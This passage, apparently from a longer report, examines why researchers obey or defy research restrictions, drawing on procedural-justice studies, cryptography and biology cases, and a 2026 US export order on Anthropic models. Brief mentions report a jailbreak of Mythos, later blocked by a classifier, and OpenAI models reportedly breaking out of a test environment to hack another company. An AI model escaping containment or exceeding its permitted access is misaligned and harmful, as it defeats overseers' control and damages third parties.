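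The order also makes later events harder to interpret. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major AI laboratory except Anthropic had signed an open letter about open-weight models by late July. The order is a more obvious explanation for the letter than the June backlash, because it made a model vanish overnight and so gave laboratories a reason to want models that nobody can switch off. The signatures are also statements of company policy, so they don't show what each company's researchers use.

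A better test would begin in July, after access returned. Anthropic could compare customers who train language models with other programmers who had used its earlier models just as heavily. If a smaller share of the first group came back, the hidden limits would be a plausible reason, although the visible limits, still in force, might also have deterred them. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

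## Whether researchers accept the authority behind a rule

The British psychologists who compared "should" with "should not" concluded that negative wording annoys people because it makes advice seem less legitimate. An authority is legitimate in this sense if people believe it has the right to make a rule and ought to be obeyed. If that belief matters as much as some psychologists and criminologists think, researchers could react very differently to two identical bans depending on who issued them and how.

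### Tyler's account of obedience

The American psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people obey the law mainly because they think they should, and only partly because they fear punishment. He based this on telephone interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 and second interviews with 804 of them a year later. *Understanding Legal Compliance* (Hamilton, 1991), a review of Tyler's book, explains that he found personal morality and the legitimacy of the law dominated decisions about whether to comply. Legitimacy depended heavily on whether the police and courts followed fair procedures.

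Psychologists call this perceived fairness procedural justice. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, describe four parts:

- voice, meaning that people can give their views before a decision;
- neutrality, which requires decisions based on facts and rules that apply to everyone alike;
- respect for people's rights and dignity;
- trust in the authority's motives, which depends partly on whether it explains its decisions honestly.

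In one study, about 30 percent of people who called the police for help said the problem went unsolved, but they judged the police mainly by how officers had handled the request. This finding is useful to regulators because any ban will disappoint someone. A virologist whose experiment is forbidden might similarly accept the decision if she thought the agency had listened to her.

Tyler's review of deterrence research, published by the consultancy NSI (2024), concludes that punishment often reduces crime, but usually not by much. The likelihood of punishment matters most and its severity least. In a study of drug laws, differences in the perceived risk of an offence explained about 5 percent of the variation. That corresponds to a correlation of about .22, roughly as strong as the link between anger and persuasion in research on reactance. Tyler and Mentovich add that threats can weaken people's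 sense of obligation, so the authority then has to watch them more closely.

Under this theory, bans on dangerous research should be easier to accept than other bans, because people accept restrictions more readily when the behaviour harms others. Smoking bans gained legitimacy once the public knew that smoke harmed bystanders. A ban on risky virus experiments also protects bystanders, but only scientists who believe the experiments are dangerous will accept it for that reason.

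Fair treatment also seems to matter more when it comes from someone in the same group. Tyler and Mentovich describe an experiment in which an experimenter wearing either a Berkeley or a Stanford sweater was rude to Berkeley students. The students' self-esteem fell only when the sweater was from Berkeley. Scientists might likewise care more about a slight from a panel of fellow scientists than from a trade official, but the experiment did not test obedience.

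### Sherman's theory of defiance

Punishment reduces offending in some people, increases it in others and makes no difference to the rest. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman tried to explain why in *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance* (1993). He defined defiance as a net increase in offending caused by a "proud, shameless reaction" to a punishment. In the language of research bans, this is backfire with a particular emotional cause. Bouffard and Piquero (2010), in *Defiance Theory and Life Course Explanations of Persistent Offending*, list the four conditions that Sherman thought necessary:

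- the offender considers the punishment unfair;
- he has weak ties to society;
- he feels that the punishment brands him as a bad person;
- he refuses to feel ashamed.

Sherman expected people with strong ties to be deterred by an unfair punishment if they accepted the shame and unaffected if they rejected it. In his theory, then, an unfair punishment is not enough to produce defiance.

Bouffard and Piquero tested the theory on 212 men born in Philadelphia in 1945 who had at least one contact with the police. The men described their first contact in a later interview, and police records showed whether they had any later contacts.

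| View of the first police contact | Men | Had further police contact |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 109 | 52.3% |
| Unfair, strong ties | 57 | 61.4% |
| Unfair or stigmatising, weak ties, accepted shame | 34 | 79.4% |
| Unfair or stigmatising, weak ties, denied shame | 12 | 66.7% |

Sherman's theory predicts the most offending in the last row, but the highest figure is in the row above. After adjusting for race, IQ and earlier misbehaviour, Bouffard and Piquero found that the odds of further contact were nearly three times as high for men who accepted the shame as for men who thought their treatment fair. The men who denied the shame did not differ significantly from the men who felt fairly treated. Only 12 men denied it, though, so two more offenders would have raised that group's figure from 67 to 83 percent.

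The measures were also crude. The study used dropping out of high school as a measure of weak social ties, and reporting no fear after the first police contact as a measure of denying shame. A man whom the police had stopped a dozen times since may also have remembered the first contact more bitterly. The data fit Sherman's full theory less well than they fit a simpler idea, that people with little to lose offend more when they feel unfairly treated.

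Most professional scientists have jobs, grants and reputations to lose, so Sherman's theory predicts little defiance from them, even under a ban they consider outrageous. Niels Ferguson, a cryptographer who found an attack on Intel's video encryption, was furious and saw nothing shameful in his work. Strictly applied, the theory predicts that threats would make no difference to him, but they led him to withhold the attack.

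Defiance can appeal to respectable people when they see it as a way to argue against a law. Bouffard and Piquero cite a 1996 study of people's intentions to commit corporate crimes, in which participants counted the chance to challenge an unfair law among the benefits of breaking it. Some of those who posted DeCSS seem to have thought the same way.

### Resisting an authority and dismissing it

The Australian social scientist Valerie Braithwaite based a different theory of defiance on her work with taxpayers. *Defiance in Taxation and Governance* (Braithwaite, 2009) distinguishes people who resist an authority from people who dismiss it. Resisters object to how the authority behaves but accept that it should exist. Dismissive people reject its power over them and try to avoid or outmanoeuvre it.

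In *Resistant and dismissive defiance towards tax authorities*, Braithwaite lists five attitudes that people signal to a regulator: commitment, capitulation, resistance, disengagement and game playing. One person can hold several. In *Motivations for Tax Compliance*, Tan and Braithwaite (2018) found that small-business owners in New Zealand sometimes cooperated with the tax authority and sometimes defied it, depending on the circumstances. Tan and Braithwaite suggest that better treatment can reduce resistance, since resistance is a grievance about how the authority treats people.

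The dispute over dangerous virus research included objections to how the restrictions were defined and objections to having them at all. Ron Fouchier asked the US government to specify more clearly which experiments it had paused, so that he could continue the others. A clearer definition would have resolved much of his complaint. Vincent Racaniello's remark that "you cannot tell scientists what to work on" sounds dismissive, and no definition would answer it. Critics of Anthropic's hidden limits on AI development work were similarly divided. Some mainly wanted the limits disclosed, while others wanted them removed.

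Threats can provoke either kind of defiance. According to *Deterrence, Coping Styles and Defiance* (Braithwaite and Reinhart, 2013), taxpayers become resistant when feeling oppressed outweighs their moral thinking about tax, and dismissive when a wish to take control also outweighs it. Yet in the same longitudinal data, people who perceived a stronger deterrent evaded less tax. A threat can evidently make some people resentful and still improve compliance overall.

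### Does fairness cause compliance?

Most of this evidence is correlational. It typically comes from asking the same people whether the authorities are fair and whether they themselves obey the law. But someone who is law-abiding by temperament may also think better of the police than someone with many unpaid fines does. Hamilton warned in 1991 that Tyler's causal models were theories, and that other models might fit his data equally well.

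Survey answers can also be false. When Tyler first asked 1,575 Chicago residents whether they had ever taken inexpensive items from shops without paying, all of them said never. In the second round he offered gentler options, such as "almost never", and the answers varied.

In 2017 the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued that nobody had shown that fairer treatment by the police makes people more law-abiding. They later reviewed several newer studies in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* and still found no convincing evidence of a causal connection.

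Studies that follow people over time give a partial answer. In *Turning defiance into compliance with procedural justice*, Murphy (2016) repeatedly surveyed tax offenders and people who had recently dealt with the police. She concluded that procedural justice can promote compliance, though she relied on self-reported behaviour. But *Reassessing the Relationship Between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* examined whether young offenders' views of police fairness came before their views of police legitimacy, and concluded that fairness might not be an effective way to build legitimacy among them.

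*Reforming the Police Through Procedural Justice Training* (2022), by David Weisburd and colleagues, is perhaps the best experimental reply to the critics. The trial covered 120 crime hot spots in three American cities and compared officers trained intensively in fair treatment with officers who were not. Recorded crime was 14 percent lower where the trained officers worked than where the others did, but residents there did not rate the police as significantly more legitimate. The trial therefore supports fair treatment as a policy but leaves Tyler's explanation of why it works in doubt.

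### Scientists who feel unfairly treated

There is less research on scientists, and it mostly concerns everyday rules. *Scientists' Perceptions of Organizational Justice and Self-Reported Misbehaviors* (Brian Martinson and colleagues, 2006) used an anonymous survey of about 3,200 NIH-funded scientists. Those who thought their field distributed rewards or made decisions unfairly reported more misbehaviour. An earlier paper from the same survey reported that a third of the scientists admitted to at least one of ten serious kinds of misbehaviour in the previous three years.

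About half of the scientists approached did not reply. The survey also could not show whether the sense of injustice or the misbehaviour came first, and a scientist who cuts corners has a motive to believe that the system is unfair. The perceived injustice concerned careers and rewards, and most of the misbehaviour was ordinary sloppiness or dishonesty. Nobody had banned these scientists' research, so the results bear on defiance of a ban only by analogy.

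In *The IRB Paradox* (2005), Patricia Keith-Spiegel and Gerald Koocher argued that an overzealous institutional review board (IRB), the committee that must approve research on human subjects, could encourage the deceit it exists to prevent. They reasoned that researchers who feel mistreated may start to mislead the board, which will rarely find out. A psychologist might, for instance, make a study sound blander than it is. Their argument is conceptual, based on research about fairness at work, and does not establish how often such deceit happens. It is plausible, because half of the scientists in Joanna Kempner's survey removed controversial words from their grant applications after a political attack. However, those scientists were trying to avoid trouble and may not have felt any grievance against the NIH.

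Ruthanne Huising and Susan Silbey (2011) observed how a university applied environmental, health and safety rules in its laboratories. *Governing the Gap* describes staff who accepted that written rules never quite match laboratory work. To keep the gap small, they talked to people across the university, looked for the source of each problem and worked out practical arrangements. Huising and Silbey called this "relational regulation".

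Their fieldwork explains how compliance came about, but it had no comparison group, so it can't be used to estimate how much the approach helped. It suggests that a scientist's opinion of a distant agency may matter less than Tyler's theory implies. She might think a federal waste rule is absurd and still label her bottles correctly because the safety officer down the corridor is reasonable and once helped her get a fume hood repaired.

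### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government gave Anthropic an order covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models the company had released on 9 June. The order's fairness was in dispute from the first day. A week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a scheme under which developers could voluntarily show new models to the government in advance. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

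After learning of the Amazon researchers' jailbreak, officials contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June. Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) gives the two sides' conflicting accounts of what followed. One source said the company brushed off the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic said officials gave no details in the first call and only asked the company to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes.

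At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required Anthropic to get a government licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the requirement would last until further notice and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

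Lawyers doubted he had the power to do this. Anthropic's customers use its models over the internet, and the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Congress was even considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

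### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter referred to the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. An administration official told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had alarmed the government. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected, which might take a few weeks.

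In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, defended the decision before a House committee. He denied that a phone call had prompted it and said officials had assessed for themselves how dangerous it would be to let the model spread. According to S&P Global (2026), he attributed the technical assessment to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

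The letter named a danger but gave no evidence that these two models posed it. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the factual basis. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, they also asked whether other companies' models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

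Officials had some reason not to make the details public, since letters of this type are normally private and publishing a working jailbreak would have helped people use it. But they could still have given Anthropic the details in writing. The company says it received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

The secrecy also encouraged people to guess at the government's motives. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) noted that some people suspected the government of singling Anthropic out, and argued that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by explaining the threat. Officials might have had purely technical reasons,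 but outsiders could not check.

### Compliance and protest

Anthropic obeyed the order that evening. It also shut off both models for Americans, which the order did not require, because it could not reliably check its users' nationality. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it was complying with the order but disagreed with it. It argued that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that applying the same standard to every company would halt almost all new releases.

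Anthropic did not deny the government's right to intervene. It wanted officials to be able to block unsafe models through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In Braithwaite's terms this complaint is resistance, and the qualities Anthropic asked for closely match Tyler's list of what makes a procedure fair.

Two days later, security specialists protested in the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026), led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook. They asked the government to lift the order and commit to "an open, scientific and transparent process" for judging AI risks. More than 100 people signed within a day, Ortutay (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI*. The signatories argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding software flaws but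 not uniquely good, and that the order took the models away from defenders while China's were only months behind.

They wanted any government regulation of models to be based on scientific evaluations with advice from industry and academia, made through a democratic process, enforced openly with time to fix problems, and no more restrictive than public safety required. They admitted that not all of them thought regulation was the right approach, but they could apparently still agree on a demand for fair procedure.

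Even some opponents of the order criticized the letter. SC Media reports that Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had previously described as a threat. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security company, thought the letter contradicted itself and pointed out that most defenders had never had access to Mythos anyway.

Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on 15 June, and the talks continued for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos. He withdrew the whole order on 30 June, saying his department had spent two weeks working closely with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable.

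By then, Anthropic had trained the new classifier that blocked Amazon's method. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted that it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials.

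### Why Anthropic obeyed

A company can think an order unfair and still carry it out in full. Anthropic had little choice, because any foreign customer's continued access to Fable would have proved a violation. It had also filed to go public and could not easily risk a criminal case. But fear may not fully explain its compliance, since Anthropic had said the government should have the power to block models. It is impossible to tell from a single case how much of a company's compliance comes from respect for the law and how much from fear of the penalty.

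The security specialists' behavior is weaker evidence of compliance. The order applied to Anthropic, so the specialists had nothing to disobey, and many already used other models for the same work.

A simple model suggests when legitimacy should matter most. Let B be what someone gains by breaking a rule, p the chance of getting caught, L the resulting loss, and M the value she places on obeying an authority she accepts. She obeys if

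pL + M > B

Suppose a researcher would gain $10,000 by breaking a rule (B) and lose $200,000 if caught (L). If she is certain to be caught, she will obey whatever she thinks of the authority. If the chance of being caught is 1 percent, her expected loss is only $2,000, and she will obey only if the value she places on obeying the authority (M) is more than $8,000. Nobody has measured M for scientists. It would be negative for someone who enjoys defying the authority.

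### Would dispersed researchers do the same?

Researchers can be governed even when they are spread out. Virologists work in many universities, but most American virologists depend on the same funder, and they stopped their experiments when it asked. The people who copied DeCSS were also spread out, but they did not depend on the film studios for grants, and the studios could not sue them all.

Researchers who accept a rule may still break it when enforcement is weak. The peer reviewers in the ICML experiment had all said they would accept a ban on language models, and they were unlikely to be caught breaking it. Many used the models anyway, although they had no evident dispute with the conference.

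An order like Lutnick's would be much harder to enforce against a model whose weights people had already downloaded. The government would have to reach thousands of researchers, many of them abroad, instead of one company that could shut the model off. Researchers with jobs to protect would probably stop using the model openly, as Ferguson withheld his paper. Others could keep a copy at home, and the model would be available again if even one of them reposted it.

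An unexplained order might do the most damage among foreign researchers. Tyler and Mentovich report that fair procedures matter less to people who do not see the authority as part of their own group. A researcher in Toronto or Bangalore has little reason to feel that the US Commerce Department represents her, and even less if its order singles out foreigners.

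## Consulting researchers before restricting them

A government that wants researchers to accept a rule can ask for their views before writing it. In some of the fields that have most readily obeyed restrictions, researchers helped draft them. But consultation usually changes the rule as well as researchers' opinion of it, because officials tend to drop the clauses that draw the most complaints. Researchers may then comply because the rule is mild rather than because they were consulted.

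Suppose an agency drafts a ban on 100 dangerous experiments, each planned by a different scientist, and 60 percent of the scientists would obey. The agency consults them and narrows the ban to 60 experiments, and 85 percent of the scientists still affected obey, a rise of 25 points. If 80 percent would have obeyed the narrower ban without any consultation, then 20 of those points come from narrowing the ban and five from being heard. The narrower ban also stops fewer experiments, 51 instead of 60.

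### Experiments on voice

In a laboratory, psychologists can separate being heard from getting one's way by asking for someone's opinion and then ignoring it. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley did this in 1990 with 179 undergraduates, who had to work towards a goal. Some students gave their views before the experimenter set the goal, some gave them only afterwards, when it was too late to change anything, and the rest had no say.

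Students who spoke too late to affect the decision still judged the procedure fairer than students who had no say, and those who spoke in time judged it fairer still. Their sense of control over the decision explained only part of the benefit of speaking. People evidently value being heard for its own sake, and value it more when it might affect the outcome.

Researchers may not need to speak to feel that a consultation was fair. In *Action or opportunity*, another laboratory experiment, 100 undergraduates differed in whether they had a chance to give their views and whether doing so seemed likely to help. Having the chance to speak predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, but actually speaking did not. If researchers respond the same way, a public comment period could make the process seem fairer to many who never send a comment. However, a sample of 100 could easily miss a modest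 effect of speaking.

Consulting people can also make matters worse. In the 1970s the psychologist Robert Folger and his colleagues found that people who had been allowed to give their opinion could be more dissatisfied with a bad outcome than people who had not, if they learned that their peers also thought it unfair. Scientists often discuss new rules with each other, so consulting them and then ignoring a widely shared objection might cause more dissatisfaction than not consulting them at all.

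These experiments measured how fair people thought a decision was, and none of the students stood to lose a grant or a career. The research on policing shows that scholars dispute whether perceived fairness leads to obedience. Most of the studies come from Western countries, usually the United States, and people in more hierarchical cultures seem to mind less when nobody asks for their opinion.

### Two attempts to control cryptography

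American cryptographers have faced both a rule that academics helped to write and one that the government largely imposed. In the late 1970s, academics began to publish encryption methods that worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), an account prepared for the National Academies, reports that in 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer, giving only his home address, warned an engineering society that a planned symposium could lead to prosecution under arms export law. The society held the symposium, but faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them. A Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

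The following year, the government ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device secret or risk two years in prison. It gave no reason and no time limit. After a public outcry, it withdrew the order within a few months.

In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group with money from the National Science Foundation. Its nine members included university administrators, the NSA's general counsel, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies. They considered compulsory review of all cryptography papers and rejected it, partly because they had not sought security clearances and so could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. They also thought researchers would be more likely to cooperate with a voluntary scheme.

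Under the scheme they recommended, authors could send a manuscript to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither the author nor the journal had to comply, even after an appeal.

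By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers this way. It had concerns about two, and the parties resolved both to everyone's satisfaction. The field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a substantial share of its output. But MIT already routinely sent all its cryptography papers to the NSA, and some of the 46 may have reached the agency even without the study group.

Davida was the only member to dissent, and taking part had not changed his mind. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge directly useful in real systems, and he feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. The NSA was not entirely satisfied either, and worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through as more researchers entered the field.

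The export controls of the 1990s met much more resistance. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. He later said he released it that year because of a clause in a Senate bill that would have pressed makers of communications equipment to let the government read users' messages. Zimmermann was already working on the program, so the bill affected when and how he released it more than whether he wrote it. Even so, the release is one of the better examples of a proposed restriction provoking what it was meant to prevent. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and brought no charges.

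Opponents of the controls also used a loophole for printed code. The State Department allowed the export of a cryptography textbook containing printed source code, but refused to allow the export of the same code on a disk. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, and volunteers in Europe later rebuilt a newer version legally by scanning its printed code. Daniel Bernstein sued the government over his own code. An appeals court ruled for him but then agreed to rehear the case, before the government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000.

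It would be easy to conclude that consultation made the difference, but little else about the two cases was the same.

| | Review scheme of 1981 | Export controls of the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Who designed it | A group that included academics and the NSA | The government |
| Penalty for ignoring it | None | Criminal prosecution |
| People affected | A few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together | Programmers, software companies and their customers |
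| Commercial demand | Small but growing | Large, as shopping and banking moved online |
| How code spread | Mostly on paper | Over the internet |

The 1981 scheme is hard to compare with the export controls of the 1990s, if only because their penalties differed. The scheme was voluntary, so nobody could defy it. Companies in the 1990s also had a financial reason to oppose export controls, since foreign rivals could sell stronger encryption than they could. If officials had consulted Zimmermann in 1990, he would probably still have thought that everyone should have strong encryption.

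In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let the authorities hold a spare key. It invited public comments, and nearly all of them were hostile. It still adopted the chip as a standard in 1994, but few people bought phones that used it.

Consultation did not permanently settle the earlier dispute either. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists the NSA's review of material for open meetings among the practices that provoked conflict between academic and government cryptographers. Negotiation over particular terms seems to have worked better. In December 1980 the NSF attached a reporting requirement to a grant for the cryptographer Leonard Adleman. MIT, where Ronald Rivest had also applied for a grant, objected that the requirement was unnecessary and conflicted with university policy. According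 to Wallerstein, MIT and the NSF agreed on new wording and Rivest got his grant. This is a little evidence that consultation helps, but its effect is hard to separate from that of a milder rule, since MIT wanted the wording changed.

### Restraint that began with researchers

Researchers have sometimes proposed restrictions themselves. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, about bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses. The group included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the technique.

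About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what should come next. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments, and to keep deferring the riskiest ones. In 1976, the NIH turned this approach into rules for the research it funded.

Scientists in the United States and Western Europe generally observed the 1974 pause, but some in the Soviet Union, which was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme, continued to work with recombinant DNA. The pause was less demanding than it seemed, since it lasted only months and left many other experiments open. Lawyers at Asilomar had also warned scientists that they could be liable if someone got hurt, and many scientists expected Congress to act if they did not. The same doubts about how much researchers gave up, and how voluntarily,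 apply to the flu researchers' 2012 pause on H5N1 research.

The rules that followed had at least one well-known violation. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing rivals to clone the gene for rat insulin and used a carrier molecule that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the clones and repeated the work with a certified carrier. The violation resulted from haste and late paperwork rather than defiance of the rules.

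Mirror life is a more recent case. A mirror organism would consist of molecules that are mirror images of those in all known life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and recommended that nobody try to create them. One of the 38, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

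In July 2026 the US government's new policy on high-risk research made the restriction official for federally funded scientists. Scientists who might have fought such a rule had already asked for one. But nobody yet knew how to make what they were giving up, and they could still study individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. Researchers still disagree about the steps in between, such as building a mirror ribosome, the machinery a cell uses to make proteins. Researchers who want to take those steps have more to lose, so any limit on them will be a better test of whether consensus produces restraint.

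Scientific consensus has failed to restrain a researcher in at least one famous case. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to create babies from gene-edited embryos until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him. In December 2019 a Chinese court found that he had forged ethical review documents, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan.

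He Jiankui had taken part in the field's discussions, including a meeting on the ethics of gene editing in Berkeley in 2017. Several American scientists knew something of his plans, and some advised him against them, but none stopped him. He seems to have expected admiration, and he presented his work as consistent with ethical principles, which doesn't look much like defiance. Even when a field agrees almost unanimously, one ambitious member can still act against the consensus, so enforcement is also needed when a single violation does serious harm.

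### Surveys of AI researchers

If officials consulted AI researchers, the answers would depend heavily on the question. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That majority combines people who would accept a slightly slower pace with people who want to halt the work, and the two groups would respond very differently to a ban.

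O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and let them answer in their own words. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3 percent gave existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparable. This need not contradict the survey that Sandle reported, because someone who worries most about disinformation may also worry about extinction, and may want to slow AI down for either reason. But it suggests that a ban justified only by the risk of extinction would address the main concern of few researchers.

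Conditional questions get more agreement. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for AI companies to halt work together when a model proves too dangerous, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI "should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". Much of the agreement comes from the word "sufficiently", since everyone can accept the statement while disagreeing about whether any particular model is dangerous enough.

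*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) covered a narrower subject, AI systems that might have feelings or other experiences. Respondents rated policies from –2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Proposal | Average among AI researchers | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Governments should ban such systems | –0.91 | 249 |
| Governments should discourage them | –0.53 | 256 |
| Governments should pass regulation now | –0.09 | 253 |
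| Governments should never regulate them | –1.17 | 255 |
| Developers should adopt safeguards now | 0.79 | 257 |

The researchers disliked a promise of no regulation even more than a ban. They were almost evenly balanced on regulating now, whereas members of the public averaged 0.81. A government that offered researchers only a ban or no regulation would miss the safeguards that most of them would accept.

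Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that could do AI research (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet the group was divided over "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from governments or developers if crossed. Almost all preferred transparency measures, such as compulsory reporting on how far companies had automated their own research.

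The sceptics' objections were mostly practical. A precise limit, such as a score on a particular test, may have little to do with the danger it is meant to track, and a vague one is hard to enforce. One researcher at a leading company predicted that checking whether people obeyed would be "a nightmare". Another thought that any limit chosen now would look silly later and might block useful work. Better drafting could answer some of these objections. But transparency also burdens researchers much less than prohibition does, which may partly explain its popularity.

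Only 25 of the 182 people whom Field and colleagues invited agreed to an interview, and the sample was not random. Among those interviewed, researchers at the leading companies regularly discussed AI systems that improve themselves, with their managers' encouragement. Academics were more sceptical, and one said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

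Which specialists an agency consults also matters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, while academics and engineers both averaged above 3. An agency that consulted only safety researchers would hear strong support for restrictions, and might be surprised by how other experts reacted.

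### "Pacing the Frontier" and its opponents

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help restrain their own industry. In a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*, they warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance beyond human control. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face.

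The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that no company could credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would overtake it. The companies wanted a neutral body that could verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. A researcher can therefore work as fast as possible today and still sincerely want a binding limit. Such support is conditional, however, because signatories who came to believe that a rival was cheating would lose their main reason to obey.

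*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list saved on the first day, with 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Of these, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from elsewhere. The total passed 1,300 within days. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) quotes an estimate from the first evening that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of the staff counted for Google and DeepMind. The staff totals came from LinkedIn and include people who do no research. Senior scientists signed at a higher rate, among them the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

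Despite their number, the signatories held different views on pacing research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes some of their comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

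Mowshowitz praised the drafters for separating preparation from action and for leaving the full extent of the danger unstated, which allowed people with different beliefs to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, accused them of "softpedaling" for the same choices. People are more likely to sign a mild request, just as they are more likely to obey a mild rule. The list of signatures doesn't show how many of these people would obey an actual limit on their work.

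It does suggest that people who object to one restriction may accept another. In June, Dean Ball condemned Anthropic's hidden limits on AI development as "secret sabotage", but in July he signed the statement. By then he worked for OpenAI, which had endorsed it, so his new job may have influenced him. But signing was also consistent with his earlier criticism, since a public plan that applied to every company would not have the features he had objected to.

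Four days before *Pacing the Frontier*, Microsoft organised a letter defending open-weight models. It eventually had 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. The signatories argued that relying on a few closed models was not inherently safe and would leave critical technology in the hands of a few providers. They also defended distillation, in which developers use one model's output to train another. Willison thought the letter was meant to prevent government limits on open models, which were reasonable to fear after what had happened to Claude Fable 5.

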